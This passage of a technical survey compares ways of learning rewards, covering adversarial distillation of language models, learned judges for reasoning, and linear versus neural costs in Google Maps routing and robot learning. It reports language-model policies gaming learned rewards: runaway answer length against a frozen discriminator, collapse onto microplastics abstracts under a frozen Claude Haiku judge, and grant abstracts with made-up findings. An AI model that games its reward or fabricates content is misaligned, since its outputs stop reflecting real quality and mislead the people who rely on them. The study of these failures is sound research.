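The same loss trains the reward models in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, but on different pairs. In that method, people choose the better of two answers, and developers usually fit the reward model to these choices once, then freeze it before optimising the policy. In Chi and colleagues' method, GAD, the teacher's answer is always labelled better than the current student's, and the reward model keeps changing as the student trains. Human choices carry information about which differences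 matter, but GAD's discriminator is trained only to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, so it can reward the teacher's style as readily as its accuracy.

The students had 3 to 14 billion parameters and trained on 200,000 chat prompts with answers from GPT-5-Chat. The table shows the scores GPT-4o gave one 7-billion-parameter student.

| | Before distillation | Fine-tuning | GAD | Teacher |
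|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts like those in training | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.7 |
| Average of three other prompt sets | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 |

Human raters also preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost all comparisons. But its answers to the chat prompts averaged 414 tokens, compared with 320 after fine-tuning and 329 for the teacher, so a preference for longer answers could explain part of the gain.

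*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best score for an answer is log(teacher's probability / student's probability), plus a constant for each prompt. As in GAIL, the reward therefore changes with the student. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student does the reverse. The scores of A and B then differ by log 16 ≈ 2.77. If half of the student answers in the discriminator's batch come from earlier versions that gave A and B equally often, the difference falls to 2.01, so one unusual update has less effect on the reward.

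Ma and colleagues tested this remedy, a form of replay buffer, using student models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and about 192,000 GPT-5 answers. It improved results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over training the discriminator only on new answers. The discriminator's accuracy also fell below chance once with the buffer, compared with six times without it.

### Rewards for reasoning

On maths and programming tasks, developers can often train a language model with an exact checker that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A learned reward is most useful where no checker exists, but researchers can test how good it is on tasks that have a checker by hiding the checker from the learner.

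Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, uses a single language model as both policy and critic. The critic reads an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, writes out its reasoning, and then either chooses one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for choosing correctly, and the policy gets 1 when the critic chooses the policy's answer by mistake. Both get a smaller reward for a tie. In a test on maths problems, a tie reward of 0.55 worked best for the critic. Guessing between two indistinguishable answers earns 0.5 on average, so the critic does better by declaring a tie unless its chance of being right is above 55%. A tie also gives the policy a steady reward instead of a random one. However, the derivation from maximum likelihood covers a reward for single answers, not this comparison.

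*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) uses a separate language model as the judge. The judge takes the prompt and the final answer as input, but not the reasoning. The reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the reference data. To keep the judge from becoming too accurate, the algorithm skips most of the judge's updates while its accuracy is above a threshold.

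The table gives the percentage of correct answers for both methods. RARO has only a same-size critic because its policy and critic share one model. In Countdown, the language model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and in Countdown-Code it must give the solution inside a small program. The last task is to work out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures.

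| Task | Fine-tuning | Learned reward, same-size judge | Learned reward, larger judge | Exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARO, Countdown (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.7 | 54.4 | – | 57.7 |
| RARO, DeepMath problems (7 billion) | 42.3 | 57.5 | – | 66.2 |
| Bou and colleagues, four-digit multiplication (0.6 billion) | 0.5 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4 billion) | 93.8 |
| Bou and colleagues, Countdown-Code (1.7 billion) | 44.9 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32 billion) | 85.8 |
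| Bou and colleagues, SMILES to formula (8 billion) | 94.5 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32 billion) | 67.9 |

Learned rewards beat fine-tuning by a wide margin on four of the five tasks. The reason is clearest in multiplication, where the reference answers contain none of the intermediate steps. On Countdown, models trained with RARO learned to try a combination, note that the result was "too high", and try another. Although they can't delete a mistake, they can correct it before giving the final answer. On the SMILES task, fine-tuning did much better than training with any reward, perhaps because explicit reasoning matters less there.

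The learned reward's small leads over the exact checker in multiplication and Countdown-Code are within the margin of error, and Bou and colleagues trained longer with the learned reward. Its lead is larger on the SMILES task. If all the answers to a prompt are wrong, an exact checker gives each of them 0, and GRPO has nothing to learn from. A judge might give them 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so GRPO still makes the answer that scored 0.3 more likely.

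Bou and colleagues found that larger judges gave better rewards, but Chi and colleagues found that a discriminator larger than the student slightly lowered the scores. Skipping updates may keep a large judge from overwhelming the policy. RARO depends on its own stabilisers. With 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 41.3% of DeepMath problems with its replay buffer and 35.4% without it, about the same as fine-tuning (35.7%).

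Both papers also tested writing, where no checker exists. GPT-5 preferred RARO's poems to the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for poems from a fine-tuned model. Bou and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter judge to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write abstracts for US medical research grants from the title alone. Biomedical experts who saw a real and a generated abstract side by side mistook the real one for the fake in 55% of cases, up from 44% before training. But the generated abstracts included made-up preliminary findings, because the reward measured how much an abstract resembled real ones, not whether it was true.

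Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted AIRL to demonstrations that include the reasoning. Their critic classifies reasoning token by token. Its positive examples are the expert's texts and any text by the policy that reaches the same final answer. Its negative examples are the policy's other texts and expert texts with inserted errors. Including expert and policy texts in both classes discourages the critic from judging by style. However, on maths problems, comparing final answers with the expert's is close to having an exact checker, so the method uses more information than RARO does.

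The experiments covered three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on school maths, medical questions and a broad science test. The learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, using the best spacing of rewards for each case. The spacing matters a great deal. With a 7-billion-parameter model on school maths, fine-tuning reached 70.1%, rewarding only the last token reached 85.8%, and rewarding every token reached 38.4%. Rewards for every token were still useful for finding errors. For one model, the sharpest fall in reward came within one token of a planted mistake 66% of the time, compared with 12% by chance.

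### Should the reward be learned separately?

Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards should not depend on a policy at all. Joint training ties what the reward network learns to the behaviour that one policy explores. Developers have to repeat the work when they replace the policy, and they can't correct a mistake without retraining. Malomgré and Simoens call this *alignment waste*. Ma and colleagues' formula supports part of the argument, because a reward that compares the teacher with the current student is not a lasting description of good answers.

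Their alternative is to learn a score for how typical a situation is of the expert, using only expert data and, where available, negative examples. An adjustable function then turns this score into a reward. Developers can change the function, add corrective examples or edit the network, and use the resulting reward with many policies. For language models, they suggest building the reward on interpretable features of text, so that people can inspect it. Automated testers would search for bad behaviour that receives a high reward, experts would review the findings, and each correction would have to pass further tests.

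This position paper includes a toy illustration but no experiments on language models. To guide exploration, Malomgré and Simoens use the score as a shaping potential, so errors in the score cannot change the best policy. This also means that a correct score cannot fix a best policy that is unsafe, and for that case they propose a direct penalty.

The main objection to a fixed reward is that a policy will exploit it once the policy moves away from the data on which the reward was trained. Chi and colleagues tested this by training a discriminator on a fine-tuned student's answers, freezing it, and then training the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. With joint training, the student remained stable for thousands of steps.

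Bou and colleagues saw a similar failure when they used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a frozen judge of research abstracts. They told Haiku that the real abstracts were biomedical and showed it a real one for comparison. The policy's reward kept rising, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts it wrote were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a jointly trained judge, the policy wrote varied biomedical abstracts. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because Haiku was a different model from the jointly trained judge and had no training on the reference abstracts.

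A fixed reward can still work for a limited amount of training, as it did in RFT's single round. Neither frozen judge received the audits and corrections that Malomgré and Simoens propose, so these failures don't refute their full scheme. The audits would correct errors in the reward, much as joint training does when optimising the policy exposes errors and the next reward update fixes them. Audits would be slower, but a person would approve each change. Nobody has tested whether they could correct the reward quickly enough while a policy is being optimised against it.

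Joint training also doesn't rule out reusing the reward with another model. Fanconi and colleagues used rewards trained with two other language models to choose among 16 answers from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy improved in all 18 combinations of reward and test set, including those where the reward was trained on a different subject from the test set. But choosing among 16 existing answers is a much easier test of a reward than training a new policy on it, which they did not report.

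## When are linear features still the better choice?

When people already know which features matter, a weighted sum of those features might do as well as a neural network, and it is easier to train and check. For example, a road can be described by its length, speed limit and surface, and a cup of coffee by its tilt, whereas the features of a good poem are hard to list.

### Route choice in Google Maps

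Barnes and colleagues (2023) made the largest comparison, in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They learned costs from about 110 million recorded trips on a network of 200 million road segments. They compared designs in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham, by counting how often each design's lowest-cost route exactly matched the route the traveller took.

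One of the cost functions gives every road segment its own weight, with a penalty that pushes most of these weights to zero. It is still linear in its features, with one feature per segment that equals 1 on that segment and 0 elsewhere. The learned cost functions in the table all started from the hand-tuned one and used the same training method, which minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the recorded trips. This method assumes that a driver chooses randomly, in the maximum entropy sense, for a limited number of turns and then follows the lowest-cost route.

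| Cost | Parameters worldwide | Driving: exact matches | Driving: loss | Two-wheelers: exact matches | Two-wheelers: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | – | 44.8% | – |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 3.93 | 49.4% | 3.63 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 3.59 | 50.0% | 3.30 |
| One weight per road | 360 million | 49.3% | 26.75 | 54.1% | 8.87 |
| Network plus one weight per road | 360 million | 50.3% | 2.88 | 55.6% | 2.66 |

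Replacing the weighted sum with a network gained only 0.7 percentage points in driving, though with 360,000 test trips that is well beyond chance. The average overlap with the driver's route did not improve. Under maximum margin planning, the linear and neural costs both matched 42.4% of driving routes. The network had only two hidden layers of 18 units, so a larger one might have gained more.

Adding a weight for every road helped far more. With this many trips, most busy roads have their own data, so it matters less that nothing learned in one state carries over to another, which was Abbeel and Ng's objection to this kind of cost. The loss is high because when a driver doesn't take the route that the per-road cost ranks first, the model often gives the actual route almost no probability. That hardly matters for recommending one route, but it would matter for predicting traffic. Adding the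 network fixed this problem, and the combination had the most exact matches.

The per-road weights were also easy to inspect. Barnes and colleagues looked up the largest ones and found errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the learned weight cancelled the penalty. In Spokane, the map marked a stretch of road as drivable despite the flexible posts across it, and the learned weight penalized it. A network has no single parameter for each road, so this kind of search would not work on it.

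Linearity also simplifies computation. To save memory, Barnes and colleagues merged any segment that has only one exit with the next segment and added their features. With a linear cost, this leaves the total cost unchanged because w·(f₁ + f₂) = w·f₁ + w·f₂. With a neural network, merging is only an approximation, although it had almost no effect on accuracy in their test.

A second benefit of linear costs is that they make it easier to keep the partition function finite, which is not guaranteed on a map with loops. If every junction offers three onward roads of cost c, there are 3ⁿ routes of n roads, each with weight exp(−cn), and the sum is finite only if c is above log 3 ≈ 1.10. Barnes and colleagues proved that the weights of a linear cost that keep the partition function finite form a convex set, so any weighted average of two such settings also keeps it finite. They have no such result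 for networks. In practice, the plain maximum entropy method produced large spikes in the loss when costs came close to zero, and they controlled these with careful starting values, learning rates and stopping rules. Their own method avoids the problem because it looks only a limited number of turns ahead.

The network requires extra computation only during training. Afterward, either kind of cost function can be evaluated once for every road, and an ordinary route planner can find routes using the stored values.

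### Teaching features one at a time

Few robots have millions of demonstrations. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) asked people to teach a robot arm a missing feature directly. Suppose the coffee robot carries the cup over a laptop, and its features include the tilt of the cup but not how close it is to the laptop. The person places the robot's hand above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels safe. The recorded movement is called a *feature trace*. The method assumes that the feature decreases along the trace and, unless the person gives other values, that it starts at its highest value and ends close to zero.

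A small network learns the feature from pairs of states. If φ is its output, the model says that state s has more of the feature than state s′ with probability

exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

and training makes the earlier state of each pair the likelier one. A trace of 31 states contains 465 such pairs, which is why a few traces go a long way. Further terms in the loss push all traces towards the same starting value and the same final value. The finished feature then joins the others in a weighted sum, and the robot learns its weight from the person's corrections.

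In the first tests, two features were known and one was missing. A deep maximum entropy method, used for comparison, received the two known features and the raw state, a list of 27 numbers. The researchers measured each learned reward's error on 10,000 states from the arm's whole range, many of them far from any training data. The taught feature gave a lower error in all three tasks at every amount of data up to ten traces or demonstrations. The network's error did not fall steadily with more demonstrations.

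Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, then removed the known features, so people had to teach every feature from scratch. The true reward depended on one, two or three features. For each feature, the feature-learning method got up to ten traces and one demonstration, while the deep method got up to ten demonstrations. Because demonstrations are longer than traces, the deep method had more data, about 1,900 states compared with 1,100 in the largest task.

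With one simple feature, the distance from the table, the taught features and the deep method performed about equally. With two or three, the taught features gave a more accurate reward and better movements. Experts taught the features in these comparisons, but twelve volunteers, all with technical backgrounds, also taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. When only one feature was missing, the volunteers' features still beat the deep method, even though it had expert demonstrations from the real robot. When volunteers taught all three features, their features had no reliable advantage over the deep method.

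The true reward in these tests was always a weighted sum of the same features that people taught, which favours the method. It would do worse if a person forgot a feature or cared about an interaction between two features. Bobu and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of random features, the outputs of untrained networks, and it did consistently worse than the deep method. So the advantage came from what people had taught about each feature, not from the linear form alone.

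### Driving cost maps that start from a hand-made rule

Engineers can also put their knowledge into a network's starting weights. *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning* (Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner, 2016) used 25,000 demonstrations from 13 drivers in central Milton Keynes. The network turns a grid of laser measurements around the vehicle into a cost map. The maximum entropy loss corrects this map only in cells that the drivers or the planner visit, so most of the map gets no direct feedback.

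The researchers already had a hand-made cost map, which marks a cell as an obstacle if the heights measured in it differ by more than a threshold. They first trained the network to reproduce this map, which gives feedback in every cell, and then continued with inverse reinforcement learning. The second measure in the table is a distance between the drivers' paths and paths sampled from the model, and lower is better for both measures.

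| Cost | Negative log-likelihood | Distance from drivers' paths |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 56.40 | 0.286 |
| Network, random start | 47.54 | 0.218 |
| Network, started from the hand-made cost | 46.77 | 0.182 |

The hand-made start improved the likelihood only slightly but cut the distance by another 17%. It also helped with a task closer to safety, telling drivable paths from artificial paths that end in a collision. The hand-made rule rarely accepted a collision path but rejected many drivable ones. The network with the hand-made start accepted almost as few collision paths as the rule and many more of the drivable ones.

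The network also corrected the rule where height differences are misleading. A drivable slope can exceed the rule's threshold, stairs can stay below it, and an underpass has a large height difference because the laser hits both floor and ceiling. An engineer could write a feature for each case, but only after noticing it. However, every learned map showed false obstacles beyond about 13 metres, the length of the demonstrations, so the hand-made start did not fully solve the problem of missing data. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not test a learned linear cost, so the results can't show how much of the improvement needed a network.

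### Matching learned features without a reward network

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching feature totals, but lets networks learn the features. It uses *successor features*, ψ(s, a), which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy will accumulate after taking action a in state s. A network can learn them the same way as a critic, with a vector of features in place of the reward.

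Suppose again that the learner accumulates 0.3 units more tilt than the expert and 0.4 more closeness to chairs. Among all weight vectors of a given length, the one that makes the learner look worst points along the difference, (−0.3, −0.4). The reward is therefore

−0.3 · tilt − 0.4 · closeness

and the value of an action is the same weighted sum applied to ψ(s, a). GAIL trains a discriminator to find the learner's worst shortcoming, whereas here a subtraction finds it exactly. The method needs only the expert's states, not the actions. But as with GAIL, the reward becomes uninformative once the learner matches the expert.

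Jain and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated tasks with a single demonstration each. It averaged 810 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 676 for GAIfO, a version of GAIL that compares pairs of successive states. When both used a weaker policy learner, the averages fell to 793 and 562, so feature matching was also less sensitive to the choice of policy learner.

It was more sensitive to how the features were learned. These are average scores for six ways of getting them:

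| Source of the features | Cheetah (2 tasks) | Quadruped (4) | Walker (4) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next state from the features and the action | 797 | 793 | 834 | 810 |
| Separate the expert from the learner (adversarial) | 593 | 781 | 750 | 731 |
| Compress and reconstruct the state | 762 | 639 | 747 | 707 |
| Predict the action between two states | 765 | 155 | 850 | 555 |
| Random, untrained network | 654 | 605 | 452 | 553 |
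| Estimate the travel time between states | 681 | 210 | 786 | 534 |

Two of the trained feature sets did about as well overall as random features, and both failed on the quadruped. Predicting this would have required the true reward.

Feature matching's lead also depends on which method it is compared with. Diwan and colleagues tested it, using the recommended features, against their trust-region method, which has a neural reward. The two scored about equally on HalfCheetah, but on Ant feature matching reached 0.36 of the expert's score and the trust-region method reached 1.00. Feature matching trailed by 0.22 to 0.25 on Walker, Hopper and Humanoid. The two methods also use different policy learners, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the reward representation.

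For their transfer tests, Diwan and colleagues switched to a reward that is linear in the outputs of a trained encoder. It imitated less well than the neural reward, scoring 0.49 against 0.81 on Hopper and 0.83 against 1.05 on HalfCheetah, though the scores come from separate experiments. They report retraining and transfer only for the linear version, which transferred better than AIRL, but that doesn't show that the linear layer was the reason.

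### Which guarantees survive when the features are learned?

Abbeel and Ng's bound on performance still holds if the true reward is a weighted sum of the learned features. With hand-made features, an engineer can at least judge whether the list is complete. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that one generally can't ensure that learned features are complete without inside knowledge of the reward, and offer their scores as evidence that the features are rich enough.

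Small errors in the features can also add up. If the best weighted sum of features differs from the true reward by at most δ in every state, the learner's discounted return can fall short of the expert's by up to 2δ/(1 − γ), even when their discounted feature totals match exactly. For δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the maximum shortfall is 10, equal to losing 0.1 of reward at every step.

The guarantee about the number of demonstrations becomes useless when the features are learned. Abbeel and Ng's formula gave about 19,000 demonstrations for 15 features. With the same tolerance, it gives about 219,000 for the 128 features in Jain and colleagues' networks, which learned from a single demonstration. The formula also assumes that the features were fixed before anyone looked at the demonstrations. A feature chosen because it fits a particular set of demonstrations can match them by accident.

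The learning problem is convex only if the features are fixed. The last stage of Bobu and colleagues' approach is therefore convex if the robot learns the weights from demonstrations. Training the features is a non-convex problem, and even the best weights for a bad feature give a bad reward. Learning the features and weights together is the same kind of problem as learning any neural cost.

The proof of global optimality for very wide networks avoids this by keeping the features close to their random starting values. Bobu and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both found random features clearly worse than the best alternative. Their networks were far from infinitely wide, so these results don't contradict the theorem, but they suggest that at practical sizes much of a network's benefit comes from feature learning, which the proof leaves out.

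### Does a network remove feature engineering?

Wulfmeier and colleagues wrote in 2015 that convolutional layers remove the need for precomputed features, provided the states form a regular grid. Later papers often repeat the claim without this condition. Vijayakumar, Atmanand and Somayajula (2024) say in *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* that a network makes manually designed features unnecessary. But their boat-docking network receives the boat's velocities and maps of the surroundings, the goal region, the boat's past path, and each cell's nearness to the goal. Someone had to decide that nearness to the goal matters, and a linear method could have used the map of it too.

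Researchers in the other studies made similar decisions. Bobu and colleagues couldn't train features reliably on positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated in the data, so they used only one of them for each feature. In the driving study, the researchers shortened the demonstrations, replaced the network's ReLU units and stopped training early. Barnes and colleagues started from hand-tuned penalties, split the world into regions with a separate model for each, and had specialists with at least five years of experience help clean the data. For a walking humanoid, Diwan and colleagues suggest first computing the body's speed, the height of the torso and the effort of the actions, then letting a network build on these. They found that such choices can greatly improve the learned reward.

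Choosing inputs for a network is usually less demanding than designing features. An engineer can supply a height map without knowing how to tell stairs from a slope, or a goal map without specifying how its importance changes near a wall. A network mostly saves the work of specifying how the inputs combine. The engineer still has to choose the inputs, and must also tune new settings whose effects are harder to predict than the effect of adding a feature.

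### What should decide the choice?

A linear cost is the better choice when people can name the relevant quantities, demonstrations are few and someone has to approve the result. Its behaviour outside the data is predictable. If each degree that a coffee cup tilts adds 0.5 to the cost, a tilt of 40 degrees adds 20, even if no demonstration went beyond five degrees. A neural network could assign almost any cost to that tilt. The linear cost may be wrong, since coffee spills suddenly at some angle, but an engineer can see the assumption and change it.

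One weight per state makes sense in the rarer case where the environment stays the same and the demonstrations cover nearly all of it. Those weights are useless on a new road, so combining them with a network, as Barnes and colleagues do, is safer wherever the map changes.

If people know what matters but can't write a formula for it, they can teach the features separately and learn only the weights from demonstrations. Successor feature matching suits a robot that can practise a lot but has only one expert demonstration (possibly without recorded actions), and that needs a policy but not a reusable reward function.

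A neural network is worth the trouble when the input is raw sensor data or when the cost depends on combinations of features that nobody has listed. Binaryworld is an artificial example, and the stairs and underpasses of Milton Keynes are real ones. The almond-pouring robot is a less clear example, because the linear cost it was compared with used only raw measurements and their products. Where good features already exist, as they do for the road network, fitting the linear cost first and measuring what a neural network adds on held-out demonstrations is sensible. If the neural network is better, the linear cost can still provide its starting values.
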